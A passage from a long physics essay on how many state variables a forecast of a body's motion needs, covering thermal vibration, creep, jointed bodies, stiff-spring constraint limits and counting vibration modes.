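Thermal motion also changes the bar's length. In thermal equilibrium, a spring of stiffness k fluctuates in length by about √(k_BT/k). The bar's stiffness along its length is Eh²/L, or 2 × 10⁸ newtons per metre, so at room temperature the fluctuation is

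ΔL = √(k_BT L / (E h²)) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ m

This is about half the width of an iron nucleus. A single iron atom strays some 2,000 times as far from its place, roughly 10⁻¹¹ metres, but the atoms' movements mostly cancel in the length of the whole bar. About four fifths of the variance in length comes from the lowest lengthwise mode, in which both ends move, so even thermal motion is slightly correlated between distant parts.

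| Cause | Formula | Change in the bar's length |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal vibration at room temperature | √(k_BT L / (E h²)) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ m |
| Acceleration of 10 m/s² along the bar | ρaL² / 2E | 2 × 10⁻⁹ m |
| Spinning end over end, ten turns a second | ρω²L³ / 12E | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ m |
| Warming by one degree (α = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per degree) | αL | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ m |

Thermal vibrations have a negligible effect on the bar's motion, even though they hold most of its energy. At room temperature they hold several thousand joules, while the bar thrown at 10 metres per second has 4 joules of kinetic energy. But the thermal energy is spread over 2.5 × 10²⁴ modes with unrelated timing, so almost none of it changes the bar's shape.

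### How vibrations turn into heat

After a hammer blow, the present forces alone no longer determine how the bar bends. Predicting the exact position of its ends requires two more numbers for each vibration mode that the blow excited, the mode's amplitude and its timing. Damping eventually makes those numbers unnecessary. If the bar loses a thousandth of its vibration energy in each cycle, a plausible figure for steel, the lowest mode has less than 1 per cent of its energy left after one second.

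The quadratic formula for U doesn't account for this loss. If it were exact, the modes would never exchange energy, and a struck bar would ring forever in a vacuum. The formula omits smaller terms, proportional to the cube and higher powers of the displacements, that transfer energy between modes. Defects in the crystal and heat flowing between the compressed and stretched sides of the bending bar also take energy from the vibration. The energy could in principle return to the bending mode, but this is very unlikely, because with 0.1 joules that mode has more than 10¹⁹ times the average thermal energy of a mode, and there are 2.5 × 10²⁴ other modes for the energy to spread among. Once it has spread, the bar is about three thousandths of a degree warmer.

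Damping removes the vibrations but can also change the rigid-body motion. Internal forces can't change the angular momentum of a body floating in space, but they can reduce its rotational energy by turning some of it into heat. For a body spinning about one of its axes of symmetry, that energy is L²/2I, where L is the angular momentum and I is the moment of inertia about that axis, so the energy is lowest when I is largest. A 20 by 10 by 6 centimetre brick spinning about its long axis could lose about 72 per cent of its rotational energy by ending up spinning about its shortest axis instead. A real brick flexes slightly as it wobbles, and over a long enough time the flexing causes this change, which would never happen in an ideal rigid brick. The Newton–Euler equations therefore remain accurate from one second to the next but miss the slow drift.

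### Where temperature belongs

Wentworth asked his readers where temperature fits into the gearbox. Heat consists of atomic vibrations driven by internal forces, which cancel from the equations for the body's total momentum and angular momentum, so heat does not directly affect the body's motion. A hot bar and a cold bar with the same size, shape and surroundings follow the same path.

Heat changes quantities that the equations treat as parameters. Warming the steel bar by one degree lengthens it by 1.2 micrometres, about 600 times as much as accelerating it at 10 m/s² does. Its moment of inertia rises by 24 parts in a million, and a bar spinning freely in space would slow down by the same proportion because its angular momentum stays constant. Heating also softens the bar. Steel's Young's modulus falls by roughly 3 per cent when it warms by a hundred degrees, which lowers the bar's vibration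 frequencies by about 1.5 per cent. Temperature may also affect friction when the bar touches something else, just as hot brakes can lose their grip.

One number is usually enough to describe all this, because heat evens out. Differences in temperature along the 10-centimetre bar fade in about a minute and a half, and differences across its 1-centimetre thickness fade in about a second. After that, the temperature follows an equation of its own:

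C dT/dt = P − k(T − T_air)

where C is the bar's heat capacity, about 37 joules per degree, P is the rate at which friction or some other source heats it, and k measures how easily heat escapes to the air. With a typical value of k, the bar takes about a quarter of an hour to lose most of its excess heat in still air. Adding T to the twelve numbers of the rigid-body state gives a closed description with thirteen, as long as the forecaster knows the temperature of the air. A gearbox that warms up over an hour may need the thirteenth number, but a throw lasting a second does not. If one side of a part is much hotter than the other, even thirteen numbers are too few, because the part bends and each region needs its own temperature.

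### Rigidity as a collective property

A solid transmits a push across billions of atoms even though each atom pulls mainly on its nearest neighbours, which *Emergence of Long-range Correlations and Rigidity at the Dynamic Glass Transition* (2011) treats as the defining puzzle of rigidity. When a finger pushes one end of the steel bar, the atoms there press on the next layer, and the push reaches the far end about 20 microseconds later. A liquid can also transmit pressure this way. A solid differs from a liquid because it resists a change of shape at constant volume, such as one layer sliding over another.

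The physicist Philip Anderson connected this to symmetry. The laws governing a stone are the same everywhere and in every direction, yet any particular stone is in one place and faces one way. Its atoms have lower energy when they keep fixed positions relative to one another, so, as Anderson argued in *More Is Different* (1972), only the body as a whole can respond to outside forces. The symmetry of space guarantees six normal modes that require no energy, and cohesion makes all the others require energy.

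Anderson (1989), in *Theoretical Paradigms for the Sciences of Complexity*, described rigidity as an emergent property that appears only in a large enough system. Individual electrons and nuclei are not rigid or elastic, but enough of them at a low enough temperature usually form a solid that is. At ordinary pressure, though, helium stays liquid down to absolute zero because quantum fluctuations keep its atoms from settling into fixed places. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review of the concept across several sciences, uses the same test of novelty: the whole has a property that its parts lack. Rigidity passes this test, but mass and volume do not, since the mass of a stone is essentially the sum of its atoms' masses.

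It is less clear how many particles are enough. Anderson held that the properties of a crystal follow strictly only in the limit of infinitely many particles, although he allowed that a cluster of a few thousand atoms can behave in somewhat crystalline ways. Yet small molecules have a shape, six free motions and a set of normal modes, though their shape may not be permanent. Anderson's example is ammonia, a pyramid with one nitrogen atom above three hydrogens. The nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens and turns the pyramid inside out about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second. Phosphorus trifluoride has the same shape but heavier atoms, and nobody has seen it invert at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, keeps its handedness. In a real body, unlike an ideal one, the distances between atoms stay fixed only until the atoms cross the energy barrier to a new arrangement.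 In a larger body, that barrier is usually too high for the whole body to rearrange at once, but small groups of atoms can rearrange on their own in many places.

### Creep and the flow of solids

Many solids slowly change shape under a steady load, a process called creep. Creep becomes important in a metal above roughly 40 per cent of its melting temperature, measured from absolute zero. At room temperature steel is far below that level, but lead is above it, so lead roofing can sag over decades.

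Much of the flow in metals comes from defects called dislocations, which are lines in a crystal where a layer of atoms ends partway through. When a dislocation moves one step, only the atoms near it change neighbours, which takes much less force than sliding one whole layer over another. Sausset, Biroli and Kurchan (2010), in *Do solids flow?*, note that crystals usually grow with between 10⁶ and 10¹⁰ dislocations per square centimetre. They argue that even a perfect crystal in thermal equilibrium, which has no dislocations, would flow under a small load.

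Their argument resembles the theory of how bubbles form in an overheated liquid. A shear stress σ, a sideways force per unit area that pushes layers past one another, tilts the crystal by a small angle σ/G, where G is the shear modulus. The tilted crystal stores elastic energy, σ²/2G for each unit of volume. Now imagine that the atoms inside a region of radius R rearrange into the pattern of an unstressed crystal. The region releases its elastic energy, but its boundary no longer fits the surrounding material, and the mismatch costs energy in proportion to its area. Leaving out factors that depend on the region's exact shape, the total change is

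ΔF(R) = ΩR² − R³σ²/2G

where Ω is the cost per unit area. Small regions cost more than they release and shrink back. Beyond a critical radius of 4GΩ/3σ², growth releases energy, and the region spreads through the crystal. The stress then tilts the relaxed crystal again and the cycle repeats, so the solid flows.

The waiting time is

τ = τ₀ exp(ΔF_max / k_BT)

where ΔF_max is the energy at the critical radius and τ₀ is a microscopic time. The barrier is finite for any stress above zero and does not grow with the size of the crystal. Sausset and colleagues regard this last point as essential. If the barrier grew with size, a large crystal might in theory flow but would never do so in practice. As the stress approaches zero, however, the barrier becomes infinite, and the viscosity with it. An ordinary liquid keeps a finite viscosity under the smallest stress, so the distinction between solids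 and liquids survives.

For aluminium at room temperature, Sausset and colleagues estimate τ₀ at about 10⁻⁸ seconds. Under a stress of one tenth of the shear modulus, a perfect crystal would deform by an amount comparable to its own size in about 100 seconds. That stress is around 2.6 billion pascals, and an ordinary piece of aluminium has flaws that would make it break or yield well before reaching it. In colloids, which are crystals of microscopic particles suspended in a liquid, the basic movements take about a millisecond, and all the times are roughly a billion times longer. A colloidal crystal would need a stress of about 0.3 times its shear modulus to flow at a similar rate.

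The waiting time grows extremely fast as the stress σ falls. In Sausset and colleagues' formula for crystals, the exponent grows slightly faster than 1/σ. The aluminium estimate corresponds to an exponent of about 20, so a tenfold lower stress raises the exponent to at least 200 and the waiting time to more than 10⁷⁸ seconds, compared with about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds for the age of the universe. In a steel bar standing on end, the shear stress from its own weight is less than a ten-millionth of its shear modulus, so the bar would never visibly flow by this mechanism. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the waiting time. Sausset and colleagues leave open whether faster processes exist, and they name Nabarro–Herring creep as a candidate, in which atoms diffuse through the crystal from the faces under compression to the faces under tension.

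Simulations support the main conclusion for crystals in two dimensions. *Shear-Induced Phase Behavior and Topological Defects in Two-Dimensional Crystals* (2023) simulated 14,400 particles under steady shear and found no minimum stress for flow, and a viscosity that diverged as the shearing slowed. Dislocations are easier to create in two dimensions than in three, so this is weaker evidence about a stone. *Do thermodynamically stable rigid solids exist?* (Nath, Ganguly and colleagues, 2018) describes the rigid state as metastable, meaning that it lasts a long time but is not the state of lowest free energy. A crystal in a deformed container can remove its internal stress if layers slip by whole atomic spacings. It keeps the same crystal structure, but its surface has steps and some atoms have new neighbours. In a simulated crystal of 1,024 particles, the researchers had to add an artificial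 energy cost for changing neighbours to make the rigid state truly stable under strain. Where the rigid and slipped states were equally favourable, the barrier between them was about 50 k_BT.

Experiments on soft materials suggest the opposite. *No steady state flows below the yield stress* (2009) concludes that materials such as toothpaste have a yield stress below which their viscosity is infinite, although earlier measurements seemed to show very slow flow. But toothpaste is not a crystal, and no experiment can run long enough to rule out flow on every time scale. Sausset and colleagues also predict that the stress in a flowing solid falls so slowly as the shear rate decreases that measurements over a limited range would appear to show a yield stress even if none existed. This disagreement matters much less for predicting the motion of a stone than for the theory of solids.

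For that purpose, the useful figure is how long a particular object takes to change shape under its actual load. A predictor can treat the shape of a thrown lead weight as a parameter when working out its path, but must include a lead pipe's shape in the state to predict how the pipe will hang on its brackets in fifty years, even though it looks just as rigid on any given day.

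## Bodies with joints

An articulated body is a set of rigid parts connected by joints, such as a pair of scissors, a robot arm, a door in its frame or, roughly, a skeleton. Scissors change shape quickly and only by opening and closing, whereas creep deforms a solid slowly and in countless small ways. A short list of numbers still describes an articulated body, but unlike a single rigid body, it can turn around with no angular momentum. Making real joints and rods stiffer does not always bring their motion closer to that of ideal ones.

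### What each joint removes

A rigid part on its own has six degrees of freedom, and each joint removes some of them. For n parts the count is

f = 6n − (r₁ + r₂ + …)

where each r is the number of freedoms that one joint removes. A hinge lets one part turn relative to the other about a single axis and prevents the other five kinds of relative motion, so it removes five. A ball joint holds one point of each part together but allows any relative rotation, so it removes three.

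| Connection between two parts | Freedoms removed | Freedoms left |
|---|---|---|
| Weld | 6 | 6 |
| Hinge | 5 | 7 |
| Straight slider | 5 | 7 |
| Ball joint | 3 | 9 |
| None | 0 | 12 |

The state also includes the rate of change of each of these seven numbers, so it has 14 numbers for a pair of scissors. They form a closed description if the outside forces and the friction at the rivet depend only on them. The Newton–Euler equations apply to each blade separately, as long as they include the force and torque from the rivet. The two blades give twelve equations, but the rivet introduces five unknown components of force and torque. It also supplies the five missing equations, because it prevents five kinds of relative motion between the blades.

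The inertia matrix of a pair of scissors depends on how far they are open, so a forecaster has to recompute it as the angle changes instead of treating it as a fixed parameter, as for a stone. For two thin rods crossed at their midpoints, the moment of inertia about the line midway between them is almost zero when they are closed and half the moment about the rivet when they stand at right angles.

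Like Maxwell's rule for frames, the formula for f can give too low a count, because some of the restrictions may be redundant. For a door and its frame, connected by two hinges, it gives 12 − 10 = 2 freedoms, fewer than the six of a single rigid body. They actually have seven, because the hinges share an axis and the second adds no restriction to the first. If the hinges are misaligned, the door either jams, leaving six freedoms, or strains its screws each time it opens. For four bars joined in a loop by four parallel hinges, the formula gives 24 − 20 = 4 freedoms, but there are again seven, because the loop can lean over like a parallelogram.

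### One object or two

A pair of scissors has seven degrees of freedom, compared with six for one rigid body and twelve for two separate ones. The scissors can be described as one object with a pose and an opening angle, or as two blades, each with its own pose, linked by five equations. Both descriptions cover exactly the same configurations, so the number of degrees of freedom doesn't settle whether the scissors are one object or two.

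The count gives the number of variables a forecast needs, which depends on the condition of the joint. Six coordinates are enough if the rivet is so tight that the angle stays fixed during a throw, but the forecast needs twelve if the rivet falls out. The count leaves out how strong the rivet is, how much friction it has, and which blade's orientation should be treated as the orientation of the scissors. A person who sees only one blade knows six of the seven coordinates and has no information about the seventh, which matters for the argument from redundancy.

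### Turning without angular momentum

A rigid body with zero angular momentum does not turn, because L = Iω. The parts of a jointed body can turn in opposite directions so that their angular momenta cancel.

Suppose two discs share an axle in empty space. Disc A has a moment of inertia of 3 about the axle and disc B has 1, in any units. Both are at rest when a small motor in the axle begins to turn B relative to A. The total angular momentum stays at zero, so

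3 dθ_A/dt + dθ_B/dt = 0

where θ_A and θ_B are the angles of the discs. If φ = θ_B − θ_A is the angle of B relative to A, then

dθ_A/dt = −¼ dφ/dt

When disc B has made one full turn relative to disc A, A has turned by −90 degrees and B by +270, whatever the motor's speed. The discs are then in the same position relative to each other as at the start, but the pair as a whole has turned by a quarter of a circle.

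If B turns back by the way it came, A also returns to where it began. Scissors cannot turn all the way round their rivet, so opening and closing them in space would never leave them facing a new way. A body with a second adjustable quantity avoids this restriction. Suppose that all of B's inertia comes from weights on sliding rods, and that moving the weights to half their distance from the axle cuts it from 1 to ¼. The discs can then go through this cycle:

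1. With the weights out, the motor turns B by +90 degrees relative to A, and A turns by −22.5 degrees.
2. The weights slide in, and neither disc turns.
3. The motor turns B back by 90 degrees. Its inertia is now only ¼, so A turns by +90 × 0.25/3.25, or 6.9 degrees.
4. The weights slide out again.

Every part is back in its original place relative to the others, but the whole body has turned by −15.6 degrees. Six cycles turn it by more than 90 degrees, although B never moves more than 90 degrees relative to A. The same cycle in the opposite order turns the body the other way.

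For a body with two adjustable quantities s₁ and s₂ that turns about a fixed direction, zero angular momentum always leads to a law of the form

dθ/dt = −a₁ ds₁/dt − a₂ ds₂/dt

where a₁ and a₂ depend on the present shape. The total turn is therefore the sum of many small contributions along the path through the possible shapes. It depends on which shapes the body passes through and in what order, but not on how fast. In the example of the discs, s₁ is the relative angle φ, s₂ is B's moment of inertia J, a₁ is J/(3 + J) and a₂ is zero.

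A cat dropped upside down with no spin lands on its feet by similar means. It bends in the middle, then rolls its front and rear halves, each about its own long axis, while the whole body turns the opposite way. The physicists Alfred Shapere and Frank Wilczek and, separately, the mathematician Richard Montgomery analysed such motions using gauge theory, which also describes how an arrow carried around a closed loop on a globe can come back pointing in a different direction. Measuring how far a cat has turned while its shape is changing requires a set of axes for each shape. The choice of axes is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the net turn after a full cycle of shapes.

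The cat's final orientation depends on the sequence of shapes it passes through, so it can't be worked out from the starting pose, the first and last shapes and the angular momentum alone. The description is still closed, because a simulator with the pose, the joint angles, their rates and the muscle forces can compute the turn step by step. The cat can't change its position in a similar way, because forces between its parts cannot set its centre of mass moving.

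### Replacing rods with stiff springs

The equations for the scissors assume that the rivet's force prevents exactly the motions the hinge forbids and does no work on those the hinge allows. This is d'Alembert's principle, which textbooks usually adopt as a rule for every ideal joint and rod. Drivas and Glukhovskiy (2026), in *Geometry of strong forces in continuum mechanics*, treat such constraints as idealizations and regard a weight on a very stiff spring as a more accurate model of a pendulum than a weight on a perfect rod. According to Froese and Herbst (2018), in *Realizing holonomic constraints in classical and quantum mechanics*, the two models often do not agree as the spring becomes stiffer, and whether they do depends on exactly how the question is posed.

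Rubin and Ungar proved in 1957 that the models agree if every spring starts at its natural length with no motion along it. They also found that an extra force remains if the starting velocity stretches the spring. Their proof of the extra force covered a single constraint, and Floris Takens extended it to several springs in 1980. In *Homogenization of Highly Oscillatory Hamiltonian Systems*, Bornemann and Schütte (1995) gave shorter proofs and showed that if the energy stays bounded as the springs stiffen, the positions converge to a limiting motion, but the oscillations in velocity may not shrink.

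The reason is that a stiffer spring can vibrate with a smaller amplitude and still hold the same energy. If a unit mass on a spring of stiffness k/ε², where ε is a small number, is given a speed v along the spring, it vibrates at angular frequency √k/ε with amplitude εv/√k. As ε approaches zero, so does the amplitude, and the spring looks like a rod, but the vibration still holds the energy ½v². Averaging doesn't remove this energy either. Burgos (2021), in *Strong Degenerate Constraining in Lagrangian Dynamics*, illustrates this with a rapidly oscillating cosine, which averages to zero although its square averages to one half.

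This energy affects the slow motion if the frequency depends on the configuration. For a unit mass vibrating with displacement q at angular frequency ω, the energy is E = ½(dq/dt)² + ½ω²q². When ω changes slowly, the energy changes at the rate

dE/dt = ω (dω/dt) q²

Over one cycle, half the energy is on average kinetic and half is in the spring, so the average of q² is E/ω². Substituting this gives

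dE/dt ≈ (E/ω) dω/dt

The energy and the frequency therefore change in the same proportion, and their ratio I = E/ω stays nearly constant. Physicists call this ratio the action of the vibration. If a body moves into a configuration where its frequency is 10 per cent higher, the vibration gains 10 per cent in energy, which has to come from the slow motion. With several vibrations, the slow motion behaves as if it had an additional potential energy

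W(x) = I₁ω₁(x) + I₂ω₂(x) + …

where x is the configuration of the ideal body. The usual equations for rigid rods become correct in the limit once they include the force from W.

Stiffer springs do not weaken this force. If the vibration starts with energy E₀ at a configuration x₀, it contributes E₀ω(x)/ω(x₀) to W, and a factor common to all the frequencies cancels. The force therefore depends on how the frequency varies from one configuration to another.

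Burgos gives an example in which the extra force traps a particle. A steep-sided trough runs along the x-axis and narrows with distance from the origin, so that the frequency of sideways vibration is proportional to e^(x²). Its bottom is level, so a particle under an ideal constraint would slide along it at constant speed forever. But a particle that starts at the origin with equal energies along and across the trough turns back where the frequency has doubled, at about x = 0.83. Charged particles turn back in a similar way in a magnetic field that gets stronger towards both ends. Bornemann and Schütte note that plasma physicists found the effect there before mathematicians had a general proof.

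The correction adds few variables. Fully describing each vibration takes two numbers, an amplitude and a phase, but the slow motion depends on the vibration only through its action. The action stays nearly constant, so the forecaster can measure it once and treat it as a parameter. For a body with m stiff springs, the joint angles, the pose, their rates and m actions are enough to predict the slow motion, unless two or more of the vibrations resonate with each other.

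### The double pendulum

The simplest jointed example that Drivas and Glukhovskiy work out is a double pendulum without gravity. A spring of length 1 connects a unit mass to a fixed pivot, and a second spring of length 1 connects that mass to another one. The springs have stiffnesses k₁/ε² and k₂/ε². If both were rigid rods, the pendulum would have two degrees of freedom in the plane, the directions of its arms. The springs add two fast vibrations, whose squared frequencies, multiplied by ε², are

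λ± = ½ [k₁ + 2k₂ ± √((2k₂ − k₁)² + 4k₁k₂ cos²θ)]

where θ is the angle between the arms.

The formula is easiest to understand when the arms are at right angles. Stretching the inner spring then moves the middle mass at right angles to the outer spring, which does not resist for small displacements. The inner spring vibrates with one mass, giving λ = k₁, and the outer spring vibrates with a mass at each end, giving λ = 2k₂. When the arms are in line, each spring pulls directly against the other and the vibrations mix. For k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 5, the frequencies in units of 1/ε are:

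| Angle between the arms | Slower vibration | Faster vibration |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| 45° or 135° | 1.19 | 3.25 |
| 0° or 180° | 0.95 | 3.33 |

The faster vibration has its lowest frequency when the arms are at a right angle, so when it is the only vibration, W pushes the arms towards a right angle. The slower vibration has its lowest frequency when the arms are in line, so it pushes them to fold up or straighten out. Drivas and Glukhovskiy simulated the springs with ε = 0.01 and compared them with two rigid pendulums, one with the extra potential and one without. All three moved alike when there was no vibration at the start. When there was, the springs held the arms near a right angle or in line, and only the rigid pendulum with the extra potential reproduced this.

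The force can be as strong as gravity. Lubich and Weiss (2018), in *Numerical integrators for motion under a strong constraining force*, study a similar pendulum with gravity and two equally stiff springs. They start it from rest with its arms nearly at a right angle and the outer spring stretched by about 3.5ε. However small ε is, that stretch stores 6.25 units of energy, where one unit lifts one of the masses by the length of an arm. The faster frequency rises by 14 per cent as the arms straighten, so straightening them takes an extra 0.9 units.

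Lubich and Weiss mainly wanted a fast way to simulate such systems. A standard method computes the vibrations in tiny steps and applies the slow forces, such as gravity, in occasional kicks. Each kick also pushes along the springs, which changes the actions and makes the computed path wrong. Lubich and Weiss removed the part of each kick that acts along the springs. The actions then stayed nearly constant and the positions came out right, even when the time between kicks was much longer than one vibration.

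### Why a ringing stone needs no correction

Moving or turning a free body as a whole doesn't change the distances between its atoms, or the forces and masses that determine its frequencies. Every ω_k is therefore the same at every pose, so W is constant and produces no force. In the limit of stiff bonds, a stone ringing from a hammer blow follows the same path as a silent one. Drivas and Glukhovskiy make the same observation about a single weight on a stiff spring attached to a pivot, which has the same frequency whichever way the spring points, and they needed two springs to get a correction.

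In a jointed body, the joint angle changes how the parts load one another, and the vibration frequencies usually change with it. For one constraint, Burgos proves that the ideal rule is the true limit for all starting velocities only if the constraining potential meets a geometric condition. For ordinary springs, this condition means that the frequency is constant along the constraint.

Steel scissors are jointed too, but their vibrations fade. Drivas and Glukhovskiy report from earlier work that if friction acts on the whole motion at a rate α, the extra potential W shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt). D'Alembert's principle then eventually becomes accurate again, which takes about a second in a piece of steel. A forecaster can therefore ignore W for scissors unless someone has just struck them hard. The effect persists in a molecule because heat keeps every bond vibrating.

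### When vibrations resonate

The argument for W requires each action to stay constant, but the actions can change if the frequencies have a simple ratio. With k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 4, the double pendulum's faster vibration has exactly twice the frequency of the slower one whenever the arms are at a right angle. Springs that swing sideways as they stretch produce small forces proportional to the square of a vibration, and the square of an oscillation repeats at twice its frequency. The slower vibration can therefore drive the faster one at its own frequency and pass energy to it. In simulations of this case by Drivas and Glukhovskiy, neither the ordinary rigid pendulum nor the corrected one matched the springs. They believe the limit may not be unique, so the pendulum could approach different motions for different sequences of ever stiffer springs.

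A brief resonance is less serious. Bornemann (1997), in *Homogenization in Time of Singularly Perturbed Conservative Mechanical Systems*, shows that the corrected equations still hold if the body passes straight through the resonance, because the vibrations have little time to exchange energy. But in the double pendulum the ratio falls to 2 at the right angle and then rises again, so the system stays close to resonance for much longer.

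Takens found an example in which the slow variables cannot predict the motion. Two of its vibration frequencies become equal at one point of the constraint surface, and the patterns of vibration change abruptly there. As Froese and Herbst describe, he built two sequences of motions with ever stronger confining forces. Both sequences approach the same path up to the point where the frequencies meet, but different paths after it, so no law that uses only positions and velocities on the surface can produce both outcomes. Bornemann named this behaviour Takens chaos. According to Lubich and Weiss, once two frequencies come within roughly √ε of each other, the slow motion can depend very sensitively on the starting values, and the corrected equations no longer approximate it.

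### A chain of three atoms

Chemists who simulate molecules often replace bonds with rigid rods, because simulating every bond vibration requires very short time steps. Skeel and Reich, in *Corrected Potential Energy Functions for Constrained Molecular Dynamics*, estimate that fixing bond lengths and angles allows steps about four times as long, but they warn that it produces errors in statistical averages. A chain of three equal atoms in thermal equilibrium, with two equal bonds and nothing resisting a change in the angle between them, shows where such an error comes from.

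If the bonds are stiff springs, the momenta of the atoms in equilibrium do not depend on their positions. The second bond is therefore equally likely to point in any direction relative to the first, and the probability density of the angle θ is

p_spring(θ) ∝ sin θ

The factor sin θ appears only because more directions lie at right angles to a given line than close to it. With rigid rods the atoms cannot move along the bonds, and the range of momenta left to them depends on the angle. Adding up the possibilities gives

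p_rod(θ) ∝ sin θ √(4 − cos²θ)

The square root is 2 at a right angle and √3 for a straight chain. Compared with a straight chain, a right angle is therefore 2/√3 times as likely with rods as with springs, or about 15 per cent more likely. The effect on a typical average is smaller. Angles between 60 and 120 degrees make up 50 per cent of the distribution for springs and 51.7 per cent for rods.

The potential W accounts for the difference. The squared frequencies of the two bond vibrations are proportional to 2 + cos θ and 2 − cos θ. In thermal equilibrium each vibration has an average energy of k_BT, so its average action is k_BT/ω, and the force −I dω/dθ becomes −k_BT d(ln ω)/dθ. This is the force from the potential

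W = k_BT (ln ω₁ + ln ω₂) = k_BT ln √(4 − cos²θ) + constant

which is 0.14 k_BT higher at a right angle than for a straight chain. Adding it to the rod model cancels the square root and restores the distribution for springs. Chemists call a correction of this kind a Fixman potential.

Real bonds are more complicated because they obey quantum mechanics. A carbon–carbon bond vibrates at about 3 × 10¹³ hertz, and one quantum of that vibration is nearly five times k_BT at room temperature. The vibration is therefore almost always in its lowest state, with energy ½ħω, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, instead of the classical k_BT. For a chain with bonds of that frequency, the potential ½ħ(ω₁ + ω₂) is about 0.16 k_BT higher at a right angle than for a straight chain. This is close to the classical value, but only by coincidence, since other frequencies would give different results.

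The quantum problem also has no simple limit as stiffness becomes infinite. Froese and Herbst explain that squeezing a particle towards a surface spreads out its momentum, by the uncertainty principle, so its vibrational energy grows without bound. If the frequency varied along the surface, the extra force would grow too. They therefore assume constant frequencies, but a different extra potential remains, which depends on how the surface curves in the surrounding space.

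### Threads, fluids and random forces

A thread resembles a chain of infinitely many tiny springs. Drivas and Glukhovskiy apply the theory to a closed loop of thread that strongly resists stretching but does not resist bending. Their formula for the frequencies of the loop's stretching vibrations contains the square of the thread's curvature, so a sharp bend raises the frequencies. Bending the thread while it vibrates along its length takes energy, and the thread behaves as if it were stiff. This stiffness depends on the shape and vibration of the whole loop, unlike ordinary bending stiffness, which is a local property of the material.

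Drivas and Glukhovskiy find a similar effect in a fluid that is almost impossible to compress, where sound waves replace the vibrating springs. Leftover sound can push on the slow flow if the density varies from place to place. The force vanishes in a fluid of uniform density because rearranging identical fluid does not change the frequencies of its sound, just as moving a stone does not change the frequencies at which it rings. They present these results as predictions rather than theorems because Takens's theorem covers a finite number of variables, and a thread or a fluid has infinitely many. Rigorous proofs for some of the fluid cases agree with the predictions.

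The three-atom calculation gives the probability of each angle in equilibrium but does not show how a stiff molecule moves from moment to moment as the surrounding liquid jostles it. Physicists model that motion with Langevin dynamics, which adds friction and random forces to Newton's laws. They commonly conjecture that, as the bonds stiffen, the motion approaches that of rigid rods with a Fixman potential, whatever the starting conditions. In *Realisation of constraints in underdamped Langevin dynamics*, Hartmann, Neureither and Sharma (2026) find that the correction does not always have Fixman's form and that, for some physical mechanisms of enforcing the constraint, it depends on the starting conditions.

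Their theorems cover constraints that confine a coordinate to a fixed value, such as the position of a mass tied to a wall by a stiff spring. If the mass starts at the spring's resting point, its displacement shrinks to zero as the spring stiffens, and the other variables follow the ideal constrained motion. The mass's momentum keeps fluctuating, however, because the random forces keep exciting the spring. Hartmann and colleagues can suppress these fluctuations by adding a second strong term that penalizes momentum along the constraint, and the motion then converges from any starting point. The theorems do not extend to a bond between two atoms that are free to turn, which is harder to treat because it confines the atoms to a curved surface.

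## Bodies that bend and vibrate

Scissors change shape only at the rivet, so counting joints shows how many variables a forecast needs. A ruler, a rubber ball or a tablecloth can change shape everywhere. For these bodies, the number of variables depends on the fastest motion the forecast has to include and rises gradually as that limit rises.

### Counting vibrations by frequency

Each vibrating normal mode adds two numbers to the state. A forecaster who needs only motions slower than some frequency f can leave out the modes above f and count only those below it.

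Sound in a cubic box gives a good estimate. In a standing wave, a whole number of half-wavelengths fits along each edge, so a box of side a allows the frequencies

f = (c/2a) √(n₁² + n₂² + n₃²)

where c is the speed of sound and n₁, n₂ and n₃ are whole numbers. If we plot each wave as a point with these three coordinates, the waves slower than f fill one eighth of a ball of radius 2af/c. The volume of that region, and so roughly the number of waves, is (4π/3)a³f³/c³. A solid carries one kind of wave in which the material moves along the direction of travel, at speed c_l, and two in which it moves sideways, at a lower speed c_t. Adding the three gives

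N(f) ≈ (4π/3) V f³ (1/c_l³ + 2/c_t³)

where V is the volume. In a real solid the three kinds of wave turn into one another at the surface, so the box argument is not a proof. Capoferri, Friedlander and colleagues (2022), in *Two-term spectral asymptotics in linear elasticity*, trace the formula to a physical argument by Peter Debye in 1912 and a rigorous proof by Hermann Weyl in 1915. At high enough frequencies it holds for any shape.

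In steel, lengthwise waves travel at about 5,900 metres per second and sideways waves at about 3,200. For a steel cube with 10-centimetre sides, the formula gives about 280 modes below 100 kilohertz. A cube of the same size made of soft rubber, with a sideways wave speed of 20 metres per second, has about 1,000 modes below 1 kilohertz. Lengthwise waves in rubber are so much faster that they add almost nothing to the count.

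The formula is rough when the count is small. Below 20 kilohertz it gives two modes for the steel cube, although the count should include the six motions of the cube as a whole. Capoferri and colleagues work out the next term, which is proportional to the surface area A. For a free steel body this term is about 2.5 A f²/c_t², and part of it comes from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface. The corrected formula closely matches the frequencies they computed for an elastic square, though mathematicians have not proved that it holds for every shape.

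| Cube with 10 cm sides | Modes below | Volume term only | With surface term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 20 kHz | 2 | 8 |
| Steel | 100 kHz | 280 | 425 |
| Steel | 1 MHz | 280,000 | 290,000 |
| Soft rubber | 100 Hz | 1 | 5 |
| Soft rubber | 1 kHz | 1,000 | 1,400 |

With the correction, the steel cube has about eight modes below 20 kilohertz. Six of these are rigid motions, which leaves about two vibrations. This count could still be off by a few, but it is consistent with the theory of twisting bars, which puts the cube's slowest vibration at around 15 kilohertz.

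For slower motions, the twelve numbers of the rigid-body state are enough. A complete description up to 100 kilohertz takes about 850 numbers, and beyond that each doubling of the frequency multiplies the total by seven or eight. At around 10¹³ hertz the formula gives 2.5 × 10²⁶ modes, or three for every atom in the cube. Debye ended the count there, because a body cannot have more modes than its atoms have coordinates. Raising the frequency limit therefore extends the description from the rigid-body state to the microstate. Most forecasts need fewer variables than the full count, because they can leave out vibrations that nothing has excited or that have already died away.

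### Slow bending and vibration

Like the steel bar under a slowly changing load, a body that bends a long way may need no extra state variables. Suppose a steel ruler half a millimetre thick and 2.5 centimetres wide sticks out 25 centimetres over the edge of a table. Its slowest vibration has a frequency of about 6.5 hertz. If someone gently lowers a 20-gram weight onto the tip, steadying it with a finger, the tip sinks by about 2 centimetres. If someone instead bends the tip down by the same distance and lets go, the ruler vibrates.

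Both cases follow from one equation. Likins (1966), in *Effects of Energy Dissipation on the Free Body Motions of Spacecraft*, uses it for each mode of a lightly damped structure:

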